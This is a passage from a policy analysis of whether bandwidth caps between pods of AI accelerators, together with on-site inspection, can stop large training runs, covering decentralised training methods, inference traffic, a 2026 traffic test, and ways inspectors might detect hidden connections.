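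The Covenant-72B and Google runs also used much faster links than the strictest proposals would allow. Covenant-72B's outgoing limit was 110 Mb/s, which is 110 times Scher and Thiergart's cap of 1 Mb/s, and Google's links were thousands of times faster than the cap. The effect of lower speeds can be estimated from Covenant's compression settings, which produced updates of about 2 GB each. Over a 20-minute round, sending one update takes an average of 13 Mb/s, and receiving updates from 19 other groups takes about 250 Mb/s.

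At 1 Mb/s, receiving those updates would take about 83 hours per round, so one group working alone would progress faster than all twenty together. A better way of combining the updates could reduce incoming traffic, but the limit on outgoing traffic alone would still make each round 13 times as long. The 1 Gb/s cap in Lucid Computing's design would not slow these groups. It would slow larger ones, because a rack of 72 B200s would finish its steps nine times as fast and need about 2.2 Gb/s, so the cap would make the run take a little over twice as long.

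Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds per round, which left the chips calculating for 94.5 per cent of the time. That timing is hard to reconcile with these update sizes. Sending 2 GB takes 143 seconds at 110 Mb/s, and receiving the incoming updates would take ten minutes at 500 Mb/s. The reported time would be about right if the speeds applied to each GPU instead of each group of eight. The size of the updates is a safer basis for judging a cap than the reported time.

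Covenant-72B reduced outgoing data about 2,200-fold compared with sending a 16-bit gradient at every step. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart had assumed a 10,000-fold saving, based on experiments with small models. Their assumption was therefore generous to a cheating operator, but not by much, and there is now evidence for savings of this order in a model with 72 billion weights. Incoming data fell only about 115-fold because each group downloaded every other group's update separately.

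The effect of adding more groups is much less certain. Using results from Charles and colleagues, Epoch AI estimates that going from one group to eight reduces quality as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 groups would need six times the computation of a conventional run, and 128 pods would need about 2.6 times. A determined state could probably accept a factor of 2.6. But the estimate extrapolates from eight groups to 128, and Douillard and colleagues say that how to add groups efficiently is the question that most needs study. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team found slightly worse results with 16 groups than with eight, though it expects larger models and longer training to reduce the difference.

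Epoch AI estimates that stronger compression and exchanging data during calculation would ease bandwidth limits enough for a setup like INTELLECT-1's to train a model about 16 times larger. It reasons that this would allow roughly 250 times as much computation, or 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. It cautions that many of these techniques are untested at scale or in combination, and that some will fail.

### Models too large for one group

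The most common reply to the sceptics is that DiLoCo needs a full copy of the model in every group. It also stores the starting weights and the outer momentum, which adds two-thirds to the memory for weights and training state. Streaming DiLoCo can keep most of this extra data in the server's ordinary memory. For a model of 100 billion weights, the extra data then adds only about 2 per cent to the memory needed on the accelerators, but the full copy of the model is harder to avoid.

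This reply is stronger when the model is larger relative to the pod. It is weak for Llama 3.1 405B, which fits in one pod of 128 chips, and much stronger for Lucid Computing's 60-trillion-weight model, which needs at least 16 pods.

Pluralis Research's *Agora* (2026) describes a training run in which each computer held only part of the model and passed activations to the next, so that even home GPUs could contribute. More than 300 computers joined and left over 40 days. For each unit of available computing power, the run processed 63 per cent as many tokens as a conventional H100 cluster.

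The key step was to shrink the activations. Epoch AI describes an earlier Pluralis method that confines each layer's activations to a small set of directions, which reduces their data size by a factor of up to 100. Lucid Computing's estimates assume at most eightfold compression. Hundredfold compression would reduce the slowdown in its example from 1,500 times to 15 times, or about 7 times after correcting the chip speed. A state might well accept a slowdown of that size.

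No one knows whether so much compression would work for a model thousands of times larger than Pluralis-8B. Confining the activations limits what each layer can pass on, and that limit could do more harm when the model has harder things to learn. But larger models spend more time calculating for each byte they send, which makes slow links easier to tolerate. Until someone tests the method at a larger scale, designers of a cap should treat the need for a full copy as a temporary obstacle.

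### Reinforcement learning

Pre-training also accounts for less of model development than it used to. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and the chips adjust the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is inference, and it takes more GPU time than adjusting the weights because the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from their own memory.

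Chips that write attempts can use a slightly old version of the model, often two to five updates behind, while a new version is on its way, so they need much less coordination than chips in pre-training. In INTELLECT-2, the largest decentralised example that Epoch AI describes, Prime Intellect improved an existing model of 32 billion weights with more than 800 computers writing attempts. This inference work used four times as much computation as the training, so four-fifths of the total was work of a kind that capped pods are meant to do.

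A bandwidth cap still limits how often pods can receive new weights. At two bytes per weight, a model with 32 billion weights takes almost six days to load at 1 Mb/s, but less than nine minutes at 1 Gb/s. A 1 Mb/s cap would therefore make this kind of training very slow unless the agreement allowed frequent periods of faster transfer, but a 1 Gb/s cap would hardly affect it.

This is probably the sceptics' strongest argument, because it does not depend on compressing gradients. But INTELLECT-2 started from a finished model, so it shows that an operator could improve an existing model this way, not replace pre-training. Prime Intellect trained the successor, INTELLECT-3, in a single cluster, and Epoch AI regards a larger decentralised run of this type as likely but not yet demonstrated. An agreement to stop existing models from becoming more capable still could not rely on bandwidth caps alone.

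### The shrinking cluster

Better algorithms also weaken a limit by reducing the computation that a given capability requires. Scher and Thiergart's limit depends on a dangerous run needing many pods, 128 in their Llama example. If the computation needed for the same result halved seven times, one pod could do the work in the same period, and a limit on traffic between pods would not affect it.

By the earlier estimates, which overstate the benefit of four-bit arithmetic, a pod of Rubin GPUs would be about 36 times as fast as a pod of H100s. That speedup is equivalent to about five halvings, so better algorithms would have to supply only two more.

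Al Ramiah and colleagues still support thresholds based on computation but propose revising them regularly. An expert panel would track how models perform on a broad set of tests and lower the threshold whenever a model reached a known level of performance with less computation. They point to the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its threshold without a full vote in Parliament. They admit that testing is still imprecise, so the threshold would need a wide safety margin.

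Shrinking thousands of pods is harder than lowering a number in a regulation. Pods also have to be large enough to serve the permitted models, and that minimum size doesn't depend on how much computation is dangerous. If algorithmic progress made dangerous training possible on a pod of that size, governments would have to restrict what happens inside pods or accept less efficient services.

### Networks that join distant sites

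Companies are making the boundaries of a single data centre less important by networking sites together. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the largest clusters are outgrowing single data centres and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on "scale-across" networks, which join sites in different regions. Meta's new designs include such networks, according to *OCP Summit 2026*, by company engineers Sunkad and Baldonado (2026). In June, Marvell set out a plan for optical links between data centres thousands of kilometres apart (Shilov, *Marvell details vision of optically-interconnected data centers spanning across thousands of kilometers*, 2026). Smaller companies are joining sites too. The cloud company WhiteFiber runs two data centres 83 km apart as one cluster, according to DriveNets' *Scale-across AI*, a supplier's account of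 its own product.

Electricity is a major reason to spread training across sites. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that five gigawatts is hard to find in one place but easier to find across several counties or states. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, though it expects developers to build larger single sites first.

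These networks undermine any rule that counts the chips in one building, because an operator could spread a large run over several sites that each stay under the limit. Scher and Thiergart think a verifier might therefore have to monitor data centres with as few as 5,000 chips. A bandwidth cap at the exit of each pod is much less vulnerable, because a fast cable between cities would not help a pod limited to 1 Mb/s if inspectors can confirm that the pod has no other connection.

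The spending on these networks is only weak evidence that low-communication training is not good enough for the largest models. A company that can afford fast links will buy them to avoid even a small loss of quality or speed. A state that wanted to cheat on a cap it had agreed to would not have that option and might accept a much larger loss.

Epoch AI finds that the computation in decentralised training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest conventional runs, but that it was still about a thousand times smaller at the end of 2025. It does not expect decentralised runs to catch up this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies will struggle to gather enough chips. This forecast offers limited reassurance about cluster limits, because an operator under such a limit already has the chips. The operator's main obstacle is bandwidth,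 which Epoch AI expects to be manageable.

### Whether caps can keep up

As long as training needs more bandwidth than inference, governments can respond to better training methods by lowering the bandwidth cap. A rack of 72 B200s using Covenant-72B's method would have to send about 118 Mb/s to train at full speed. Figures for DeepSeek-R1 suggest that a pod of the same size needs about 11.5 Mb/s to serve text with uncompressed tokens, or 0.7 Mb/s if each token is compressed to one bit. A cap just above what inference needs would therefore slow the rack's training updates by a factor of about 10 if tokens are uncompressed, or about 160 if they are compressed.

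Cluster limits have already lost much of their force against published training methods unless they are combined with token compression, which still gives them a useful margin, at least for pre-training in pods that serve only text. Another tenfold improvement in training methods would reduce the factor of 160 to 16, and the cap could not be lowered to compensate, because it would already be as low as inference allows. A July 2026 test of DiLoCo under a cap gives more direct evidence of how much of this margin exists in practice.

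## What tests show about traffic in training and in inference

Most of the slowdown factors in this debate are calculated. Sarbakysh and Moskvin instead measured traffic directly, by running training and inference on two small connected servers and recording how much data passed between them. They published the results in July 2026, along with the software for repeating the test.

### Two servers and one cable

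The servers were in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and each had two NVIDIA A100 GPUs, a model from 2020. A single 100 Gb/s Ethernet link connected the servers and could carry 12.5 GB/s in each direction. Under a cluster limit, each server would count as a pod of two chips.

To test ordinary training, Sarbakysh and Moskvin further trained two existing language models. One was Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights and was trained for 400 steps on web text. The other was a smaller model built from specialised sub-networks. The four GPUs held one copy of the model between them, so at every step each GPU had to fetch the weights it lacked as well as exchange gradients. Traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 GB/s with both models, although another chart in their write-up shows about 1 GB/s.

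The inference tests covered text, images and video. Llama 2 70B answered text prompts on one server, and traffic between the servers averaged about 10 KB/s. Stable Diffusion XL generated images of about a million pixels each, and traffic peaked near 700 KB/s at one request every two seconds, or roughly 1.4 MB per image. Wan2.2 made five-second video clips, which caused less traffic than images because each clip took so long to generate. Scher and Thiergart had worried that a cap designed for text might rule out images and video, but these results suggest that such a cap can allow both, at least on hardware this slow.

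Training therefore used at least 100,000 times as much bandwidth as text inference. But this comparison makes the cap look more effective than it would be with busier inference servers. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin compared the three kinds of content, they sent one text request every two seconds and got answers of about 500 words, which is only about 300 tokens per second from two GPUs. In their calculation for DeepSeek-R1, they assume 10,000 tokens per second from each GPU.

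### How DiLoCo fared

To imitate a cheating operator, Sarbakysh and Moskvin then trained Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo. Each server kept its own full copy of the model and exchanged updates with the other every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. Exchanging updates so rarely would by itself suggest a reduction of about 500-fold, so a better-tuned run would probably send less.

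The monitoring software still detected the DiLoCo run. A program on each server read the traffic counters every 15 seconds and raised an alarm if the rate passed 1 MB/s or the total passed 2 GB in an hour. DiLoCo's exchanges appeared as spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s with almost no traffic in between. Even without the spikes, the run would have been easy to detect, because a single uncompressed update for a model of this size is 16 GB, eight times the hourly limit.

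An alarm only reports a forbidden run, whereas a hard limit slows it down. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that a hard limit of 1 MB/s would keep such runs from finishing in a reasonable time. They don't give running times under that limit, but we can estimate them from their totals.

| | Ordinary training | DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Total traffic | 10 TB | 100 GB |
| Time to send it at 1 MB/s | 116 days | 28 hours |
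| Slowdown factor at 1 MB/s | about 2,000 | about 20 |
| Time to send it at 1 Mb/s | 2.5 years | 9 days |
| Slowdown factor at 1 Mb/s | about 16,000 | about 160 |

The slowdown factors assume that either run would take about 83 minutes without a limit, which is the time needed to move 10 TB at 2 GB/s. Under that assumption, a cap of 1 MB/s stops ordinary training but slows plain DiLoCo only 20-fold, well short of the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart wanted. Their stricter cap of 1 Mb/s would achieve that slowdown.

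Compression would reduce the delay further. The volunteers who trained Covenant-72B shrank their updates by roughly a hundredfold. If the same compression worked here, the whole DiLoCo run would send about 1 GB, or 0.2 MB/s on average. That is below both alarm levels and the peaks from image generation, so neither the monitor nor a 1 MB/s limit would hinder the run much. Streaming DiLoCo already spreads its exchanges over time, so a verifier cannot count on seeing spikes.

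Cheating is unusually easy with a two-GPU server, though. A limit of 1 MB/s gives each of two GPUs 500 KB/s, whereas Scher and Thiergart's cap gives each of 128 GPUs about 1 KB/s. Faster pods also finish their steps sooner, so they have more updates to send. By the earlier estimate, a rack of 72 B200s using Covenant-72B's method would need about 15 MB/s, so a 1 MB/s limit would slow it by a factor of 15 even with compression. The same scaling applies to inference, so nobody can apply a limit from this test unchanged to a rack.

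### What four GPUs cannot show

Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their work a starting point and acknowledge its limitations. The models were small enough to run on one or two GPUs. Production services often spread one model over dozens of GPUs, combine several kinds of parallelism, and reuse stored results from earlier requests, none of which the test included. The test also omitted research experiments, which take up a large share of developers' chips, and other uses of accelerators such as weather simulation. Some of this legitimate work could look like training to a monitor that measures only how much data moves.

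The test also provides little evidence about methods that adjust only part of a model. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the chips train a small set of added weights and leave the rest unchanged, so updates are much smaller. If the trained part were one per cent of the size of Llama 3.1 8B, an update would be 160 MB and cross a 1 MB/s link in under three minutes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether a limit would hinder LoRA or reinforcement learning.

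The test barely covered security. The monitoring program runs on the operator's own servers, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe this version as "trivially spoofable". The program watched only the main network card and the connections inside each server, so data could leave unseen by any other route. Readings every 15 seconds can also miss a short burst, which is why there is a second alarm on the hourly total. A hard limit applies to every byte, so it avoids the sampling problem, but it still needs protection from the machine's owner.

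The second alarm could also go off when a server isn't training anything. A server that kept up the 700 KB/s peak from image generation would send 2.5 GB in an hour, which is enough to trigger it.

The experiment shows that real training traffic on real accelerators is very different from the traffic of lightly loaded text inference, and that plain DiLoCo does not eliminate the difference. The difference that matters for policy, between compressed low-communication training and a pod serving as many users as it can, is smaller. Nobody has yet measured both on the same hardware.

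### The traffic of a busy service

Traffic between a pod and its users is the easier part to fit under a cap. According to Lucid Computing, a fully loaded rack takes in 5 to 6 MB/s of formatted text, or 30 to 60 MB/s if most prompts contain images. A rack that converts documents into embeddings, the lists of numbers that search systems compare, might send out 10 MB/s.

Much of this traffic is formatting added around the tokens. In an example from nacicankaya, a common format for streaming answers wraps the word "Hello" in 228 characters. An operator could remove most of this traffic without changing the model by having equipment outside the pod add the formatting after the tokens leave.

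Images offer no such easy saving, so they would probably need the separate, more closely monitored pods that Scher and Thiergart suggest.

The harder problem is traffic between machines working together on one answer, especially with expert parallelism. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* compares two systems for serving a model with expert parallelism. In a 72-GPU rack, each GPU can send 900 GB/s to any other. In a system built from eight-GPU servers, groups of more than eight GPUs have to use the ordinary network, at 50 GB/s per GPU. The rack produced up to 4.4 times as many tokens per GPU as the eight-GPU servers when each user received 125 tokens per second. VMware, which makes software for running data centres, similarly finds that when a model is too large for one server, communication between GPUs dominates performance in inference as well as training.

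If a drop to 50 GB/s can reduce performance that much, a cap of 1 MB/s or even 1 Gb/s between parts of a model would make the service useless. A pod therefore has to contain all the hardware that holds one copy of the model. A single rack has enough memory for that. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) describes racks of 72 GPUs with 31 TB of fast memory. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would take up 1.4 TB of that at four bits per weight.

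### Cached data

Many operators, such as DeepSeek, process prompts on one set of machines and generate answers on another, because the two jobs strain the hardware differently. Generating each token of the answer requires the intermediate data computed from the prompt, called the key-value cache, so the cache has to move from the first set to the second.

The cache is much larger than the text. Based on the design in Meta's Llama 3 paper, Llama 3.1 405B stores 2,048 numbers per token in each of 126 layers, or about 516 KB per token at two bytes per number. A prompt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 KB of text and produces 5.2 GB of cache. Moving the cache takes a tenth of a second at 400 Gb/s, 41 seconds at 1 Gb/s, 86 minutes at 1 MB/s and more than 11 hours at 1 Mb/s.

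This weakens the basic argument for a cap if the two sets of machines are in different pods. Scher and Thiergart assumed that 128 H100s read 40,000 tokens per second. Sending the cache for all those tokens would take about 21 GB/s, about a sixth of the 131 GB/s that a pod of the same size needs for standard training. Newer models store less per token, but newer pods also read many more tokens per second.

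Operators can avoid the problem by keeping both jobs in one pod. DeepSeek's 22 servers have eight GPUs each, or 176 in total, which is too many for a pod of 128. An operator could choose smaller units, or divide a 72-GPU rack between the two jobs, probably with some loss of efficiency. Operators could also use a fast link that runs only from readers to writers. It would be less useful for training, because gradients have to travel both ways, but the verifier would have to make sure that no chain of such links led back to its starting point.

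AI agents make the cache more valuable because they hold long conversations that call the model many times. Operators would rather store the cache than recompute it at each turn. AMD describes keeping it on networked storage, and NVIDIA has designed a storage processor to serve "context memory" to its next racks. NVIDIA's companion network processor, the BlueField-4, handles up to 800 Gb/s, 800 times the cap in Lucid Computing's design. Under any of the proposed caps, pods could not share such a store.

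Each pod could keep its cache on its own drives instead, but that conflicts with the stricter design's storage limit. NVIDIA's *Appendix B* lists eight 4 TB drives for cached data in a tray of four GPUs. A rack of 18 such trays would have 576 TB, compared with 4 TB in Lucid Computing's reference pod. That is enough to hold the complete training state of Lucid Computing's forbidden 60-trillion-weight model, which the company calculates at 480 TB. Drives are much slower than memory, so a pod could not train from them at near full speed. But 4 TB would hold the Llama cache for only about 77 conversations of 100,000 tokens each, and operators would surely ask for more.

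The remaining option is to discard the cache and resend the text, as random routing already requires. The text is over 100,000 times smaller than the cache, so it fits easily under a cap, but recomputing the cache makes long-running agents more expensive to serve.

### Which traffic breaks a cap

Model loading was the only part of ordinary inference that exceeded the limit in the July test. Besides scheduled periods of faster traffic, Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest assessing traffic over a longer time, so that a rare burst does not count as a violation. That works for an alarm, but a hard limit would still slow down loading. Llama 2 70B is 140 GB at two bytes per weight and would take 39 hours to load at 1 MB/s.

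The table compares the main kinds of traffic for a modern 72-GPU pod, except that the cached-data row uses one Llama 3.1 405B prompt.

| Traffic | Approximate size | Under 1 MB/s | Under 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text at two bytes per token | 1.4 MB/s | slightly too much | fits |
| Text with encryption and formatting | 5–6 MB/s | too much | fits |
| Embeddings | 10 MB/s | too much | fits |
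| Prompts with many images | 30–60 MB/s | too much | fits |
| Loading a model of 800 GB | once per model | 9 days | under 2 hours |
| Cached data for a 10,000-token prompt | 5.2 GB | 86 minutes | 41 seconds |
| One model spread over several servers | tens of GB/s per GPU | unusable | unusable |

No cap could admit the traffic in the last two rows and still stop training, so that traffic needs a different layout of pods rather than a higher cap. The first four rows are a matter of degree, and better compression or separate image pods could deal with most of them.

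### What larger pods would cost

Enlarging the pod until all the heavy traffic stays inside can accommodate cached data and spread-out models. But each increase in size reduces the maximum slowdown a cap can cause and lets a single pod do more training alone.

| GPUs per pod | Greatest possible slowdown of a 16,384-GPU run | Time for one pod of Rubin GPUs to perform 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
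| 72 | 228 times | 3 years |
| 128 | 128 times | 21 months |
| 176 | 93 times | 15 months |
| 1,152 | 14 times | 10 weeks |

The last column extends the earlier estimate for 128 Rubin GPUs and probably overstates the pods' speed, but the comparison between sizes holds even if it does. Allowing pods large enough for DeepSeek's 176-GPU arrangement would reduce safety moderately, and the slowdown of a run this size would fall just short of a hundredfold. Pods of 1,152 chips would remove most of the protection.

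A single rack therefore looks like the best pod for current hardware. The fastest links already stop at the edge of the rack, and one rack serves the largest known open models well. Operators would lose shared caches and some flexibility in dividing up the work, but governments would get a limit nearly twice as strong as with pods of 128 GPUs. This trade-off depends on manufacturers keeping the fast links within a rack of about 72 GPUs, and they are already planning larger units.

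### Caps in working equipment

Limits on outgoing bandwidth are already used commercially to protect model weights from theft. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic includes such limits in its security measures under ASL-3, the third level in the company's scale of safeguards.

This is good evidence that a leading developer can operate under such a limit, but the arrangement differs from a cluster limit in two ways. It restricts only data leaving a protected area, so chips inside that area can still exchange gradients freely. Anthropic also imposes it on itself to keep outsiders from taking its property, which gives it a strong incentive to make the limit work, whereas an operator under a treaty might want its cap to fail.

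Amodo's prototype limiter comes closer to what an agreement would need. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that in 2026 Amodo's engineers successfully used data processing units (DPUs) to limit the bandwidth of individual trays, the slide-in units that make up a rack. A DPU is a network processor with its own computing cores and memory, separate from the server's main processor. The DPU in Amodo's hashing tests was too slow because every packet had to pass through its memory twice. Limiting bandwidth is simpler than hashing because the DPU only has to count data and hold some of it back.

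Where a limiter sits matters as much as which processor runs it. The GB300 tray in NVIDIA's configuration already contains a BlueField-3 DPU, but it sits on the link for storage and management. Separate network cards carry the traffic between accelerators in different racks. Capping only the DPU would therefore slow model loading and users' requests, but not the exchange of gradients between racks. The links within the rack bypass both the DPU and the network cards, so a limiter at the tray would still leave the whole rack as one pod.

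NVIDIA's Astra design, part of the next generation of equipment, removes some of this difficulty. It lets the BlueField-4 DPU set rules for the network cards that connect accelerators as well as for outside traffic, without relying on the server's operating system. One DPU per tray could then enforce a cap on both networks. NVIDIA built Astra for cloud companies that rent out whole servers and want to keep control of the network away from their customers. Under an agreement, the verifier would have to keep that control from the cloud company itself, so it would need to control the DPU's software and have some way to know that nobody had unplugged the DPU.

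## Whether inspectors can keep a facility as declared

A cap at a pod's exit limits training only if the pod cannot exchange data another way. An operator could pass an inspection and later run an extra cable between two pods. Scher and Thiergart think inspections and cameras could check the declared equipment fairly easily. They are less confident about showing that a pod has no second connection, although they expect engineers to solve that problem. Lucid Computing includes cameras, enclosures, spot inspections and countermeasures against wireless devices in its stricter design but leaves the full analysis of physical security to later work. Both proposals depend on the building staying as inspected, but neither explains in detail how a verifier would ensure this.

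### Five conditions and the checks for them

| What must stay true | Checks | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The register covers every chip in the building | chip identifiers, power accounting | power readings are too coarse to reveal one extra pod |
| The cable map shows every link | tracing cables, cameras, opening sampled servers | software can redirect traffic through switches |
| Every cap is working | test traffic, a switch position visible on camera, control of the supply of cables and switches | nobody can fully inspect an advanced chip without destroying it |
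| No pod contains a hidden radio | opening sampled servers, metal cages, seals | transmitters are small |
| No pod contains undeclared storage | opening sampled servers, seals, monitored entrances | drives are small, and operators often have to replace them |

Storage is on the list because extra drives would let a pod hold more of a large model than the stricter design allows, and because people can carry data out of a building on drives.

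### Counting the chips

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which concerns US export controls, describes an inspection in three steps. The company submits its records in advance, inspectors compare the chips and serial numbers in the building with those reported to BIS, and the inspectors or BIS then write a report on any discrepancies. The records matter as much as the visit, because inspectors can't confirm that the right chips are present without knowing which chips should be there. The paper also recommends checking the credentials of company representatives against those submitted beforehand. In one case, a defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection.

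Scher and Thiergart warn that a determined state could defeat basic serial numbers. A secret key inside the chip is stronger, provided nobody can extract it. *Verification for International AI Governance* mentions a much simpler option for registers that inspectors update only on rare visits. The inspectors could glue glitter to each chip and photograph it. The flakes settle in a random pattern that is very hard to copy, so a later photograph shows whether the same chip is still there.

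Power accounting provides a rough check on the count. The verifier works out how much electricity the declared chips should use and compares this with what the building draws. Scher and Thiergart put the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server. An undeclared pod of 128 would add about 166 kilowatts, or 0.13 per cent of the total, which normal changes in workload could easily hide. The method is more useful for finding thousands of extra chips, though even that is difficult in a building that mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with other equipment. Power accounting also gives no direct evidence of how the chips are connected.

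### Connections that software can change

Inspectors can trace a cable from end to end, but in most networks it ends at a switch, where software controls where the data goes next. If cables from two pods reach the same fast switch, a setting may be all that separates the pods, and the operator could change it without entering the hall. nacicankaya notes that some data centres run several networks through shared switches. The blog recommends physically separate networks, because the location of a wire is firmer evidence than the addresses attached to the data.

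Google's training machines have even more flexible connections. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google builds them from "cubes" of 64 chips. Each cube fits in one rack. Electrical cables join the chips inside a cube, and 96 optical links connect the cube to optical circuit switches, which use tiny mirrors to redirect the light within milliseconds.

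Ironwood, the largest machine described, has 9,216 chips in 144 cubes of 64. In Google's earlier machines, a job that needed 128 chips had to wait for 128 idle chips next to one another. Now the scheduling software can connect any two cubes in the machine. Google can also route work around failures and start using each rack as soon as it is installed. It has kept optical circuit switching in its eighth-generation training chip.

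This flexibility would be a serious problem for a cluster limit. If each 64-chip cube counted as a pod, its optical links, which can each carry 100 GB/s in each direction, would have a total capacity of 9.6 TB/s, about 77 million times the 1 Mb/s cap. Even if an inspector photographed every cable while the cubes were isolated, software could later join them into one large training machine without changing any of the cabling in the photographs.

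Physical wiring still limits what the software can do. *Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale* (2026) explains that the wiring inside each cube is fixed and that an optical switch can connect only fibres plugged into that same switch. A verifier should therefore judge a layout by all the connections its switches could make, including indirect ones through other switches or pods. If the wiring allows no path between two pods, software cannot create one. To rule out such paths in a machine like Google's, the operator would have to unplug most of the fibres from each cube or give each permitted group its own switches. Either change would remove much of the flexibility that led Google to use optical switches.

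Inspectors also need to check the equipment that enforces the cap. *Verification for International AI Governance* finds no known nondestructive way to confirm that a finished advanced chip has no hidden functions. Destroying a sample chip doesn't verify the rest, because nobody can prove that they are identical to it. However, engineers can reliably image simpler chips with larger circuits. Limiting a 1 Mb/s link takes very little computing power, so the limiter could probably use these simpler chips.

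The scheduled fast periods are harder to secure because a 400 Gb/s connection needs advanced electronics. Scher and Thiergart note that operators could plug in a fast cable when needed and unplug it afterwards, although this might be inconvenient in the long term. The inconvenience may be worth it for a verifier, because a camera can show that a cable is missing but not whether software has disabled a port. The verifier would also have to monitor the supply of approved slow cables and switches, in case someone had altered them to run faster than labelled.

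### Keeping pods closed

A pod could also communicate by radio, so Scher and Thiergart propose putting a metal cage around each one. Their reason is that training experiments have been run over links of 500 Mb/s, about the speed of a 5G phone. This is 500 times their proposed cap, so a single overlooked device could make the cap almost useless. Lucid Computing wants inspectors to open the servers at least once and look for undeclared network parts, especially wireless ones.

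Finding a declared chip is much easier than proving that a facility has no hidden transmitter. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, proving this gets harder as electronics shrink, because smaller devices are easier to conceal and to bring into a building. To show that the facility has no hidden communication channels at all, the operator would also have to rule out less obvious ones, such as sound.

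The first inspection is useful only if the verifier can tell whether anyone has opened the equipment since. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests that inspectors work intensively at the start and then return when the operator needs to change or repair hardware, when the verifier asks to see a particular site (a "challenge inspection"), and at random. Between visits, the verifier would rely on tamper-evident enclosures, with cameras, infrared and sound sensors, and motion detectors around them. Monitored entrances would stop people from bringing in undeclared equipment or taking chips away. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would probably install their own cameras and aim them at the chips.

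Frequent repairs may be the greatest practical difficulty. At the failure rate Meta's engineers expect, a site with 100,000 GPUs would have about 80 failures a day. Many would need only a restart, but if one in ten required opening a pod, staff would break and replace about eight seals every day. Each repair would give staff a legitimate reason to be inside an enclosure with tools and spare parts. A verifier could station inspectors at the site, follow every repair on camera, or ask the operator to leave broken equipment in place until a scheduled visit. The last option requires spare capacity, which some operators already have. For example, when an Ironwood system runs four jobs of 32 cubes each, 16 of its 144 cubes remain as spares.

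Baker and colleagues list designing and manufacturing suitable tamper-proof server enclosures among the problems that engineers still have to solve.

### How many pods to open

Inspectors cannot open every server in a large data centre on every visit, so they would have to choose a sample. Suppose a site has 1,000 pods, the operator has altered 36 of them, and inspectors open 60 at random. If they notice every alteration in the pods they open, the chance of finding at least one is

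P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

Here N is the number of pods, K is the number altered, n is the number opened, and C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n pods from N. The result is just under 90 per cent. If inspectors could pick the same pod twice, the simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.036)⁶⁰ would apply and give 89 per cent.

Thirty-six GB200 racks, or 16 if their slower memory is also used, could hold Lucid Computing's forbidden model during training, so 36 is a realistic number to worry about.

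The next table shows how the chance changes when the operator alters fewer pods, or when inspectors notice only half of the alterations in the pods they open. The last column assumes each pod is a GB200 rack running at the corrected speed for Lucid Computing's design, and the altered pods work together as if they had no cap.

| Altered pods out of 1,000 | Chance of finding one if inspectors notice every alteration | Chance if they notice half | Time for the altered pods to perform 10²⁶ operations |
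|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 90% | 67% | 0.6 years |
| 16 | 63% | 39% | 1.4 years |
| 10 | 46% | 26% | 2.2 years |
| 5 | 27% | 14% | 4.4 years |

A smaller group is harder to find on any one visit, but it takes longer to finish a large run, so inspectors have more chances to find it. If they came every month and drew a new sample each time, they would make about seven visits during the run of a 36-pod group, and its chance of escaping all seven would be less than one in a million. The smaller groups would be no more likely to escape detection over their longer runs.

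Frequent visits matter more than large samples. A run on 36 pods lasts about seven months, so it could begin and end between two annual inspections. Inspectors who opened 120 pods in one annual visit would have about a 60 per cent chance of catching it. Splitting the 120 between two visits six months apart would raise the chance to about 92 per cent. Both figures assume that the alterations stay in place throughout the run and that the operator cannot undo them before inspectors arrive. Inspectors therefore need to come at short notice and choose the pods themselves.

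These calculations also assume that inspectors have a separate chance of noticing each alteration, which may overstate their chance of success. An operator would probably conceal all of its alterations in the same way. If inspectors had an even chance of recognising that method, their chance of detecting at least one of 36 altered pods on one visit would be about 45 per cent, compared with 67 per cent in the table. If they failed to recognise it on the first visit, later visits using the same techniques would not help. Inspectors would need to vary their techniques, and independent teams should try to hide alterations from them before an agreement relies on their findings.

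Opening 60 pods would also take 540 hours, assuming half an hour for each of the 1,080 trays (18 per 72-GPU rack), and the operator would have to take each pod out of service. Opening only half the trays in each pod would save time but miss half of the alterations confined to a single tray. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable today but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. According to work that Ansari cites, it is not yet feasible to combine short-notice visits with destructive tests of sampled hardware and continuous monitoring designed to detect deception.

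### Experience from arms control

States have accepted inspections of this kind at more sensitive places than data centres. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union each keep inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile plants. The Americans needed equipment to check that missiles leaving the Soviet plant were of a permitted type. *Verification for International AI Governance* credits this equipment with making the treaty succeed, and notes that its development began years before the two countries signed. The 1991 START treaty, which covered long-range weapons, also provided for continuous monitoring at missile plants and had a 500-page verification protocol. Scher and Thiergart cite START as a precedent for monitoring the entrances to data centres and think a system could be ready in under two years.

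A missile is too large to leave a factory unnoticed, but someone could carry a chip, drive or network part out in a pocket. Monitored entrances should therefore work well for whole racks of accelerators and less well for the small parts needed to bypass a cap. For those parts, the verifier would have to rely more on seals, cameras and searches.

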